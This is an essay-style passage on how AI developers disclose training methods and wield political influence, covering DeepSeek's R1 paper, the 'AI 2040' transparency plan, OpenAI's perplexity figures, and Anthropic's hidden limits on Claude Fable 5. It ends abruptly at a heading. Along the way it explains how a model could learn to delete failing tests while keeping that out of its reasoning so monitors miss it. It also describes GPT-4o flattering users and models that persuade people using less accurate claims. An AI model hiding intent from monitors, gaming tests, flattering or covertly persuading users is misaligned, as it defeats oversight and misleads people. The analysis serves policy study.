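Suppose the model writes four answers to an algebra problem and only one is right. The right answer scores 1 and the others 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training program then makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely, while limiting how much the model changes at once. With this method, an experimental version called R1-Zero went from solving 15.6% of the 2024 AIME problems to 77.9%.

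DeepSeek published this formula in 2024. If it had kept the formula secret, any employee could have leaked it easily because it is so short. Training a good model takes much more than the formula, but knowing which idea works saves a rival from testing many that don't.

In response to the reviewers' comments, DeepSeek added details about the kinds of data it had used and the model's safety, and toned down language that made the model sound human. It put the cost of the reward training at $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model. Responding to suspicion that R1 had learned its reasoning from OpenAI's models, DeepSeek denied deliberately training it on their answers, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model could contain text written by other companies' AI. *Nature* published the reviewers' comments and DeepSeek's replies.

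DeepSeek provided only samples of its reward-training data. It did not publish its internal training software or the text used to pretrain the underlying model. The reviewers could judge whether the account was coherent and sufficiently detailed, but they did not retrain R1 to check whether it was true. Researchers elsewhere, including at Hugging Face, soon provided better evidence by using the method to improve other models.

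DeepSeek also disclosed that it had rewarded R1 during training for keeping its reasoning in one language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. This slightly reduced performance. R1's reasoning was therefore scored during training, though only for its language, and people who monitor that reasoning for evidence of what the model is doing can take this into account.

### Whether publishing everything would be enough

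A few developers publish almost everything, including weights, data and training code, as the American research institute Ai2 does for its OLMo models. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on fully transparent models and concludes that this openness does not make a model as easy to check as open-source software, whose users can read the program and rebuild it.

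A user can misuse a model, an outsider can plant harmful material in its data, an employee can sabotage it, and a developer can supply a different model from the one it advertises. With ordinary software, publishing the code can help against all four threats. Programmers write code for other people to read, and anyone can easily turn the published code into a working program and compare it with the one they received.

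Nobody can check a developer's account of how it trained a model by retraining the model from published data and code. Training usually gives slightly different weights each time, even with the same data and code, so a mismatch would not prove that the developer had lied. Very few organisations could afford to retrain a large model. A dishonest developer could also hide a few harmful documents in the published data, which would be far too large for anyone to read in full. Even if someone found them, the developer could blame whoever had put them on the internet.

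Zingg and colleagues also found that publication can help attackers. Weights help them most, but data and training code can also make some attacks more successful. Defenders can study the same material, but they have no quick and reliable way to repair the weaknesses they find in a model. Existing methods for proving that a developer trained a model as it claims are still too resource-intensive or too limited for frontier models.

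These findings come from a review of other people's studies, and the researchers acknowledge that better tools could change them. They are a reason not to treat full publication as proof of honesty. Full publication still has some use, because a reader with the data can at least check whether it includes test questions. Zingg and colleagues recommend considering weights, data and training code separately.

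### What is owed to the inventor

Developers also have a moral claim to keep their methods secret, and the incentive argument for intellectual property gives that claim some support. If a team spends $50 million on 200 experiments and has to publish the three that work, a rival can copy those three without paying for the 197 failures, so the team has less reason to fund the experiments.

This claim is weaker than a homeowner's claim to a house. The team can complain if a rival hacks its computers or bribes an employee, but not if the rival makes the same discovery independently. Trade secret law generally draws the same distinction. The team is entitled to try to keep its head start, which may not last long. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, generally does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Employees who leave may not take confidential documents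 with them, but they will still remember what they learned.

The harm from disclosing training details shrinks with time. The size of GPT-4 was valuable information in March 2023, but it can hardly help a serious competitor at the end of 2026. A developer that fears losing its lead has a good reason to delay publishing such details, but a weak reason to keep them secret permanently.

The argument from incentives also depends on faster invention being good. It usually is for medicines or batteries, but this is less clear for methods that make AI more capable if the ability to monitor and control AI is not improving as quickly. The most radical recent proposal for publishing AI research describes a weaker incentive to invent such methods as an advantage.

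### The AI 2040 plan

AI 2040 is a scenario and policy plan published in July 2026. Its central proposal is Plan A, a deal between the United States and China to keep AI development safe. Each country could verify the deal without trusting the other. AI 2040's transparency proposals are meant to meet three requirements: both governments must be able to see how large data centres use their computing power, foreign states must be unable to steal model weights, and the public must still be able to use frontier models.

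The planners consider four arrangements. All of them keep the weights secret, but they treat research differently.

| Proposal | Who can see the research | Where the weights can go | Guess at the share of algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Almost everyone, almost immediately | Only secured data centres | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors inside a guarded site; others may see redacted reports | Only secured data centres | 47% |
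| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or send information out | Only secured data centres | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale AI research is banned | Existing weights stay secured | No new algorithms to leak |

The shutdown is part of a separate plan, Plan S. The planners prefer total research transparency, which would make nearly all algorithms, code and documentation public.

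Companies would still own the research data centres, but each centre would keep three databases. The first, a sealed database, would hold the weights, the calculations inside the models, some of the training data and some settings, and nobody inside or outside the company could look at it directly. The second, an internal database, would hold everything else, including the code and the models' written reasoning. Outsiders could ask for anything in it, for example by having an AI search it and write a report. The answer would go into the third, a public database, which would also record everything else that entered or left the centre. Members of the public could also buy computing time at the centre and run experiments on half-trained models.

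To make the weights harder to steal, the centre would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte per second and auction the right to use that capacity. At that rate, copying out a 2.8-terabyte model such as Kimi K3 would take 32 days, even if the thief had the whole connection. Theft would still be possible, and the planners present the limit as only one layer of defence. The limit would do little to protect a new training method, because a few pages describing it could be sent in a fraction of a second.

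The planners call the leak figures "very rough" guesses and say they are not security experts. The first figure may seem low for a policy of publishing nearly everything. The likely reason is that some progress comes from improving large datasets, parts of which would stay secret. The second figure is high because researchers could go home at night and would remember what they had learned.

The main argument for publication is about who can give governments good advice:

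1. Governments will have to decide which AI research is safe enough to allow.
2. If the methods are secret, the only technical experts with up-to-date knowledge work for the companies that the governments are trying to regulate.
3. Those experts have a large stake in the decision.
4. Publication would let independent researchers, rival companies and courts examine the same evidence and point out mistakes.

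The planners add that publication would discourage races towards dangerous methods. Many researchers would regret losing readable chains of thought, but each company has a reason to study techniques that eliminate them in case a competitor develops those techniques first. If all research were public, a company could stop worrying about a rival's secret lead and would gain little from a breakthrough it had to share at once. A public record of training would also make it much harder for a company or government to build a hidden loyalty into a model.

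The planners concede that more algorithms would leak to secret projects to build advanced AI in breach of the deal. Their main answer is to limit the discovery of powerful new algorithms. They also expect the leading companies and much of the American executive branch to oppose the idea. Companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour, because they could not hide the results.

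#### Is bad regulation the greater danger?

The preference for publication rests on the judgement that poor regulation is more dangerous than covert projects. Astra is some evidence for this. Outside experts could not object to recurrent depth until journalists discovered it, when the model was nearly ready for release. If OpenAI had published its research, the experts could have objected while the company was still deciding what to build.

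But more efficient training methods also help covert projects. Suppose a government hides a data centre with 10,000 chips, while training the best models takes 100,000. The deal gives other countries some protection because the hidden centre is too small. If a published method cuts the computing needed to a tenth, the centre can train such a model. Inspectors would have had a good chance of finding a site with 100,000 chips, but may well miss one a tenth that size.

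The case for publication also depends on the leak figures, which are guesses, so a reader who distrusts them has little reason to be confident in it. If filtering would still let 47% of algorithms leak, publishing nearly everything adds only 20 percentage points of leakage. If good security could cut that 47% to 20%, the leakage added by publication would more than double.

Governments might achieve most of the same benefit by showing the methods only to academics and rival companies that agree to keep them secret. The planners agree that this would help, but object that governments might choose the wrong experts and that rival companies share an interest in weak rules. These are real weaknesses, but officials can add experts to a panel that proves too narrow, and they can't make a published method secret again.

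Their judgement may well be right under a working deal that limits new research and lets inspectors look for hidden data centres. No such deal exists as of December 2026, so a developer that published all its methods would help competitors that kept theirs secret, and the race would continue. The plan gives governments a reason to seek common rules, but it does not show that a single company has a duty to publish its methods now.

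### Two disclosures about method

Two statements OpenAI made in autumn 2026 show that a company can reveal something useful about its methods without giving the whole recipe away.

#### What the graders see

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, sets out guidelines for training by reward. One is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

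A model that has to repair a program might write in its reasoning that it will delete the failing test instead. A grader that reads this may give it a low score. The model could then learn to stop deleting tests, or it could learn to delete them without saying so, in which case a monitor that reads the reasoning will find nothing wrong. When the grader sees only the finished work, training puts less pressure on the model to leave its intentions out of its reasoning.

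A developer can disclose in one sentence whether graders saw the model's reasoning, and a rival could not use that sentence to reproduce the reward tasks or the scoring program. Outsiders would also learn how far to trust safety tests that depend on written reasoning. OpenAI's guideline concerns what developers should do, so it does not establish what OpenAI did with any particular model. OpenAI could add a line to each system card stating what it did, including any exceptions or accidents.

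#### How well the models predict text

On 22 November OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining, in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Developers usually guard such numbers as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the "great and rare transparency".

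The measure is log-perplexity, which is the prediction error that developers try to reduce in pretraining. For a text of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37% (a geometric mean), and GPT-4 about 40%.

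Small improvements in score can accompany large changes in ability. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that models scoring below 0.8 showed what OpenAI calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. A model at about 0.76, or 47% on the same scale, began answering long-standing mathematical questions. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not pass them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

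As soon as OpenAI shared its models' perplexity scores, outsiders could use them to work out how the models had improved. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so OpenAI's progress in that period must have come mostly from training after pretraining and from reasoning models. Pretraining then began to improve quickly again. This matters to anyone trying to judge how soon more dangerous abilities might appear, and they could not have learned it by using ChatGPT.

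The figures have serious limits as a common measure. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists four that Pachocki acknowledged. Developers use different test data, perplexity does not measure any task people care about, and it misses gains from reasoning. The fourth is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. The constant c in the formula OpenAI published with GPT-4 represents that minimum. thezvi adds that models divide text into tokens in different ways. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer predictions, but each one is harder, so its score per token can look worse even if it predicts the text just as well.

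Outsiders cannot check the scores, which OpenAI measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training. The company acknowledges that the sample is small. OpenAI has a good reason not to publish the code, since future models might then train on it and get artificially low scores. An outside evaluator could repeat the measurement on OpenAI's computers, which would protect the sample and let the public rely on the result.

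Pachocki accepted that publication gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Competitors learned from the perplexity scores how good OpenAI's pretraining is, but not how to match it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also released perplexity scores by 5 December. The post argues that models with better scores can do more without writing their reasoning down, and asks all frontier developers to publish how perplexity relates to this ability.

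### Eight items under the disclosure test

Applying the test to one item at a time gives more useful answers, because applying it to methods in general would force a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Item | Bearing on risk or power | Can outsiders learn it otherwise? | Harm from release | Smallest sufficient audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | A weak clue to ability | Partly, from speed and price | Small alone, larger when combined with computing and data | A regulator |
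| Computing used in training | Helps people anticipate more capable models | Only by rough estimate | Rivals learn about efficiency and plans | A regulator for the exact figure, the public for a rounded one |
| Data sources | Affects writers, users' privacy and the meaning of test scores | Rarely | Rivals copy good sources, and attackers may plant text in them | The public for the main sources, evaluators for the full list |
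| Reward-training tasks | Shape what the model learns to do, including cheating | No | Rivals copy expensive work | Evaluators for the tasks, the public for a general description |
| Whether graders see the reasoning | Affects how far people can trust monitoring | No | Almost none | The public |
| Intended behaviour | Sets rules for millions of users | Partly, by using the model | Little | The public |
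| Training failures | May reveal dangerous behaviour or weak safeguards | Rarely | Rivals avoid the same mistakes; some details help attackers | The public for safety failures, a regulator for dangerous details |
| Efficiency tricks | Usually little, unless they weaken oversight | Not until someone leaks or rediscovers them | Rivals and covert projects benefit immediately | Normally nobody outside; evaluators if oversight suffers, with the public told of the effect |

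Google's objection about combining harmless facts applies to model size and training compute. If a developer publishes a rounded compute figure, the public can judge roughly how large an advance a new model is, while rivals will find it harder to calculate how efficient the developer has become.

People often need much less than the training data itself. A novelist, for example, wants to know whether a developer used her book. In 2023 *The Atlantic* let authors search a list of about 183,000 pirated books that several companies had used for training. A developer could offer a similar search of its own data that answers only yes or no. The risk that attackers will plant harmful text justifies withholding the exact list of websites a developer copies and when it copies them. It doesn't justify withholding the names of major collections or whether the developer trains on customers' conversations.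 Developers disclose little of this voluntarily, though EU law requires a public summary.

Deciding what to disclose about reward tasks is harder because they are expensive to build and can also reveal a great deal about a model. Suppose a developer rewards its chatbot whenever a user continues the conversation. The chatbot may learn to flatter people or keep them talking longer than is good for them. Users are entitled to know about that reward, since it works against their interests, but they do not need the thousands of conversations used in training. Something similar happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Other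 developers learned from this admission to be careful with such ratings, which also benefited their users.

Developers need not disclose every training failure. If a cheaper method only makes a model worse at arithmetic, the developer can keep that result private. DeepSeek described two approaches that had not worked in its January 2025 paper, which was generous but not a duty. But if the cheaper method makes the model more deceptive, the developer should disclose that, because other people bear the risk and other developers may be about to make the same mistake.

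Showing methods to a small audience is also risky, because evaluators remember what they see. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals. OpenAI nevertheless agreed in November 2026 to give four outside organisations access to some of its source code, training data and half-trained models, as thezvi describes. A developer can reduce the risk by showing each evaluator only what they need to answer a particular question. For example, an evaluator checking whether graders saw the model's reasoning needs the grading code and records of the training run, but not the technique that made the run cheaper.

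## Whether investment earns a larger say in public debate

Developers keep much of what they know secret, but they take a large part in public debate about AI. Their executives publish essays and policy plans, their lobbyists meet legislators, and some developers fund election campaigns. Their chatbots also answer political questions from more people than any politician could meet. The money spent on building models helps explain this influence, but whether it justifies the influence is a separate question, with one answer for a company's statements about AI and another for its models' answers to users.

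### What companies say

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts came from Congress, universities, think tanks and similar bodies, and the team approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. From a list of ways companies might influence policy, each expert chose those they thought mattered most in AI.

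| Channel | What it means | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and computing power that shape university research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only the helpful ones | 9 |
| Status | Deference to executives and to people who build AI | 7 |
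| Media capture | Influence over news coverage | 7 |

Secrecy adds directly to one of these channels, information management. One expert cited OpenAI's silence about GPT-4, which left officials knowing less about it than about earlier models. Companies also like to argue about technical details, where they have the advantage. A former congressional staffer compared debating them on those details to disputing the military's own statistics with the military.

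These counts show the number of interviews in which a channel came up, not how well it works, and 17 experts is a small sample. Most of them did not think industry had captured American AI policy, meaning bent it against the public interest. They worried more about the future, mainly about rules that would be too weak. Only three mentioned companies using regulation against competitors, although that is the usual public accusation.

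Companies have since put much more money into elections. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Debatable* in April that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI were all getting into political spending. Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not give to candidates), said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. These sums predate most of the 2026 campaign.

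### What models say to their users

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. If a change in its training moved one user in a thousand from opposing a law to supporting it, 1.2 million people would change sides. Each would do so after a private conversation, without knowing about the others.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more convincing because people had to give up money, not just tell a researcher that they had changed their minds.

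An earlier study by Hackenburg and others, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), helps explain where this ability comes from. Nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 models. Further training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, and a developer could use any of these methods without telling anyone.

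The researchers had set these models up to persuade, so their results show what a developer could do, but not that any developer is doing it. An experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in 2023 was closer to everyday use. They asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant that favoured one side. Those people were more likely to take that side, both in the post and in a survey afterwards.

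Developers' control over their models has already gone wrong in public. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and it started publishing those instructions. People noticed quickly because Grok was posting on a public site and the change was clumsy. A slight slant in private conversations would be much harder to notice.

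### Four versions of the argument

People who defend developers' influence appeal to something that comes with investment. Hardly anyone argues that spending alone earns a company a larger say. A casino owner who has spent a billion dollars on his hotel has no better claim than his neighbours to write the gambling laws.

#### The owner decides

The first version of the argument is that a company owns its model as it would own a printing press, so it may decide what the model outputs, just as it may decide what the press prints.

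American law strongly supports the first premise for newspapers. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. The *Herald* had opposed Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the state legislature, and he wanted it to print his reply. The court held that the state could not tell editors what to publish.

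The comparison between a model and a press is weaker. Everyone who buys the *Herald* gets the same front page, so readers can see its slant, compare it with another paper and complain about it. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, who usually wants help and does not expect an editorial. Researchers can measure a model's slant by asking it the same questions many times, but an ordinary user sees only her own conversation.

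Even if the comparison between a developer and a newspaper were perfect, it would establish only a freedom to speak. In *Tornillo*, the *Herald*'s freedom to print did not oblige readers to believe it or give it an extra vote in the election. A developer that owns a model may likewise set the model's opinions, within the law, but it has no right to be believed, and the argument does not entitle it to hide what it has done.

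The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) defends a narrower claim, that Anthropic has fully legitimate reasons to stop others from using its models to build frontier models. This is easier to accept because it concerns who may use a company's product and for what, not who should win an argument.

#### Builders know most

In Chalfant's article, Nathan Leamer argued that AI's builders should have a say in regulation because of their expertise. He runs Build American AI, a group affiliated with Leading the Future. He called it a "dangerous fantasy" to think that governments can regulate AI without working closely with its builders. He said builders have the most detailed understanding of their models, and rules written without them would be obsolete from the start. He also wanted academics, officials and voters to have a part.

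Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, partly agreed. He said governments are so far behind that they often do not know what to ask, but that campaign money and the movement of staff between government and industry had undermined the trust on which such cooperation depends. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, wanted AI companies to be regulated without writing the regulations themselves. He too thought the government should collect as much information from them as possible. All three thought officials should listen to developers, but they disagreed about how much developers should help write the rules.

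Developers know a great deal about their own models that nobody else knows, partly because they have kept it secret. A company that refuses to publish its methods cannot fairly demand a larger say on the ground that outsiders do not understand them. If it shared the relevant facts with officials or independent researchers, it would lose some of its advantage in knowledge, and governments would get better advice.

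Knowing how a model works is also different from knowing what a society should do about it. A developer can say how well its model does a bookkeeper's work, but it has no special knowledge of how to treat the bookkeepers who lose their jobs, which is for everyone to decide. Wei and colleagues found that companies sometimes blur this distinction. One of their experts described executives who argue that anyone who really understood the technology would not be afraid of it.

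The argument from expertise therefore supports asking developers for evidence and taking it seriously where they know more than others, but not giving more weight to what they want.

#### A seat at the table

Some people who worry about AI's dangers make a different argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Governments and other companies listen more to firms that build leading models than to small firms or campaigners.
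2. A careful developer would use that influence to get better rules and habits across the industry.
3. These benefits are greater than the harm it does by adding another competitor.
4. Therefore a careful developer should build models at the frontier.

Anthropic comes close to this view in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which says that commercial success lets the company do research on frontier models and have more effect on policy and industry norms.

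The first premise is well supported. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues described politicians who want to be near a fashionable chief executive and governments that defer to whatever looks like an industry consensus. In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held about AI were with the industry.

The second claim is harder to establish. Anthropic has asked for laws that require disclosure, which is some evidence for it. But Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, and outsiders usually cannot observe private lobbying. A company's interests can also change once it has investors and large revenues. Each developer can also think of itself as the careful one, in which case the argument would justify all of them joining the race.

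The third premise compares two effects that nobody has measured. A law Anthropic helped pass might prevent a disaster, and a model Anthropic released might have pushed a rival to hurry.

Even if all three premises are true, they show only that being at the frontier is a good way to gain influence. A person can sensibly donate to a politician in order to be heard and still think that politicians should not listen to donors more than to other people. Likewise, the argument gives a careful developer a reason to seek influence without giving the rest of the public any reason to think that influence should go to those who can afford a frontier model.

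#### The most to lose

The last version is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and a larger say the more they are affected. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey defend a principle of this kind in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), though not on behalf of companies. American agencies follow a weaker form of the principle when they publish a proposed rule and invite comments from anyone interested.

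One expert in the study by Wei and colleagues thought the interpretation of a single line of law might decide whether a company survives. A regulator that ignored what developers stand to lose could harm them needlessly, for example by ordering a three-month test when a one-week version would find the same faults.

Some people have more to lose from AI than the investors who fund it. Investors chose the risk, stand to profit from it, and can spread their money over many companies. A translator may lose her livelihood to the same models without having chosen that risk, and if the developers' own warnings about biological weapons are right, some people could lose their lives. If influence should be proportional to stakes, these people should have much more of it than shareholders, so a company that relies on this principle has to accept less influence than it has now.

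### Money and political equality

The American philosopher John Rawls explained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) why a liberty that everyone has can still be worth much more to some people than to others. Every citizen may be free to campaign against a law, but that freedom is worth more to someone who can buy a month of television advertising. Rawls accepted such differences for most liberties, but not for political ones such as voting, standing for office and political speech. He argued that these should have their "fair value", meaning that citizens who are equally able and motivated should have roughly the same chance of influencing policy, whatever their wealth.

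He made the exception because political debate has limited room. If one group buys most of the advertising and fills most of the meetings, others cannot make up for it by speaking more loudly. Officials' attention is limited in the same way, since a senator who spends an hour with OpenAI's lobbyists cannot spend that hour with a teachers' union.

This standard permits unequal influence if it comes from better arguments. A researcher who finds a flaw in a safety test and persuades a committee to change the test has gained influence through ability and effort, and this violates nobody's equality even if she works for Anthropic. Her influence would violate the equality of others if the committee heard her only because Anthropic had paid for a campaign, while an equally good researcher at a small university waited for a reply to her letter.

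The Supreme Court took another view in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which struck down limits on campaign spending. The court held that the government may not restrict some people's speech to make other people's relatively louder, a decision Rawls later criticised. One practical reason to support the court's view is that officials who can limit political spending may use that power against their critics. But a government can address the imbalance without silencing anyone, by paying for independent expertise and making lobbyists disclose their meetings. Wei and colleagues recommend measures of both kinds.

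Competition between donors does not solve the problem either. Anthropic's $20 million may offset part of Leading the Future's money in the debate over safety rules, but it does not help a citizen whose concern neither side shares.

In *Money in Politics* (2012), the American philosopher Thomas Christiano describes four ways money becomes political power. Donors can buy votes from legislators, decide which candidates have enough funds to run, and pay to change opinions. Owners of capital also have power without donating anything, because a government has to consider how they will react to its laws. If a state plans a strict rule and a company threatens to build its data centre elsewhere, legislators may drop the rule even though most voters want it.

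In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. The first statement may have been an honest warning about a badly written rule, which legislators would want to hear, or it may have been pressure. To tell which, legislators needed to know whether the company really could not comply, and OpenAI held most of the evidence.

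Christiano argues in *The Uneasy Relationship between Democracy and Capital* (2010) that private owners who use their economic position to frustrate the aims of a democratic majority fail to treat their fellow citizens as equals. It seems right that a company must be free to leave a market in which it would lose money. This is compatible with Christiano's main point, because the freedom to decide where to do business does not entitle a company to have laws written to suit it.

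There is good evidence that money brings influence, but the arguments that it should all fail except where the money has produced real knowledge. That knowledge is useful to the public only if people can tell it from salesmanship.

### How far to believe an interested expert

The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a novice who hears two experts disagree and cannot judge the subject herself. Suppose a developer says its monitoring would catch a model that tried to disable its own safeguards, and a university researcher says the monitoring would miss it. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

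A layperson judging between experts who disagree can listen to their arguments and notice whether one side answers the other's objections. She can ask how many other experts agree with each side, compare qualifications, look for interests that might bias them, and check how often each has been right before. Their track record is often the best guide, because she can check some predictions herself, such as the date of an eclipse, even if she couldn't have made them.

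Secrecy weakens several of the ways outsiders can judge a developer's claims. A researcher cannot answer an argument that depends on records she has not seen. Alvin Goldman points out that extra experts count only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Agreement among fifty of the developer's employees therefore adds little, since they share an employer and the same internal data. The developer's record is also hard to judge if it publishes only its successful predictions. Outsiders can still see its financial interest.

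A simple proposal follows from this. People should believe a developer's claim to the extent that outsiders can check it. The reasoning behind the proposal is easiest to see with Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that a claim is true after someone has made it:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the company saying it if true) / (chance of the company saying it if false)

Suppose a company claims that its model is safe to release, and before hearing this you thought the model was as likely to be safe as unsafe. A company would almost always make this claim about a safe model, perhaps 95% of the time. If nobody can check, it might also make it about an unsafe one 80% of the time, more often through optimism than dishonesty. The company is then only about 1.2 times as likely to make the claim if the model is safe (95 divided by 80), so your confidence should rise only from 50% to 54%. If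 an outside test would probably expose a false claim, the company might call an unsafe model safe only 10% of the time. The ratio is then 9.5, and your confidence should rise to about 90%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the same claim can be credible from one company and not from another.

A claim that can't be checked may still be true, so it should leave people's beliefs roughly unchanged. Many discussions of AI companies mistakenly treat missing evidence as proof that a company is lying.

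Critics' claims are often unchecked too. If a campaigner would say that a developer is hiding a dangerous model whether or not it were true, her statement deserves no more weight than the company's assurance. Some campaigners also depend on donations prompted by alarm. But the developer usually holds the records that would settle the question, so if it refuses a check that would put little burden on it, that is some evidence against it. Refusing to publish the details of a test of a model's biological weapons capabilities is not such evidence, because the developer would have reason to withhold them whether or not the model was dangerous.

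The proposal also has to allow for admissions against interest. A company gains nothing by falsely reporting that its safeguards failed. If it would admit a real failure 30% of the time and invent one 1% of the time, an admission should raise your confidence that the failure happened from 50% to about 97%, even without an outside check. Anthropic's correction of its Opus 4.5 system card, which revealed that it had trained the model on test puzzles, is credible for this reason.

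It is not always obvious whether a statement goes against a developer's interest. A company that says its model is dangerously good at hacking may alarm regulators, but it is also advertising the model's power to customers and supporting the case for keeping rivals out. It gains no such advantage from admitting that its own monitoring missed something, so that kind of admission needs much less checking.

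### Whether developers must debate their critics

Some critics want more than evidence. They think the heads of frontier companies who themselves say that AI might kill everyone should debate serious opponents in person. On this view, a person who exposes others to a grave risk owes them an answer and should not leave it to subordinates. A safety researcher who replies to critics online may argue well, but he cannot promise that the company will change its plans, and the company can disown what he wrote.

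The usual answer is that an argument's merit does not depend on who makes it. Once a researcher has shown that a technical objection is mistaken, the company's chief executive adds nothing by repeating the rebuttal in public. The principle applies less to questions about conduct, such as what result would make the company stop training a model, because only those in charge can answer them.

A public debate is a poor way to find out who is right in either case. Alvin Goldman accepts that a novice can learn something from watching two experts debate, such as that one never answers the main objection. But quickness and confidence also impress an audience, and a chief executive has usually had more practice at both than a mathematician. A company could also choose a weak opponent and then say it had faced its critics.

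A hearing is a better way to question developers than a debate. In May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry. Senators could put the same question to both men, and neither had chosen the other as an opponent. Developers could also publish written replies to the most serious objections, signed by someone with the authority to act on them. They owe the public reasons that others can examine and a chance to ask further questions, but they don't have to accept every invitation to a debate.

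### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic deliberately gave some users weaker answers without telling them when it did so. The case is hard because Anthropic had disclosed the policy, had a safety reason for it, and was restricting a use that its terms of service already banned.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card. According to a passage that Willison (2026) quoted the next day, new safeguards would make Fable less effective at helping with requests about developing frontier language models, such as how to design chips for training them. These limits would "not be visible to the user", whereas requests about hacking or biology were visibly sent to a weaker model. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

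The card named three ways of doing this. Anthropic could reword a request before the model received it, add patterns of numbers called steering vectors to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in some direction, or apply a small extra set of trained weights. In each case, the user gets an answer that looks like an ordinary attempt to help.

Criticism began within hours. Sharon Goldman reported in Fortune that it came from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic as well as from its regular opponents (*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it greatly strengthened the case that talk of safety is an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic told Goldman it had made the wrong tradeoff, apologised, and promised to make the limits visible.

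In a message that Willison (2026) quoted on 11 June, Anthropic's account for developers explained why the safeguard was originally hidden. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so Anthropic could release Fable sooner and interfere with fewer innocent requests. Anthropic said that from that week it would openly send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and give programmers who use the service directly a reason for each refusal. It revised the system card on the same day. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) dates the removal of the hidden safeguard to 10 June, which fits the announcement better than the change itself.

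The revised card describes the visible safeguards in place of the hidden ones. Anthropic notes in a list of changes at the front that an earlier version of the safeguards existed, and confirms in a later section that it altered Claude's capabilities while the model was running. In that section, Anthropic also says that early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning and what it calls apparent distress in the model, but that the version it launched did not increase this distress. Readers who want the original wording now have to find an old copy or a quotation.

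#### What was wrong with it

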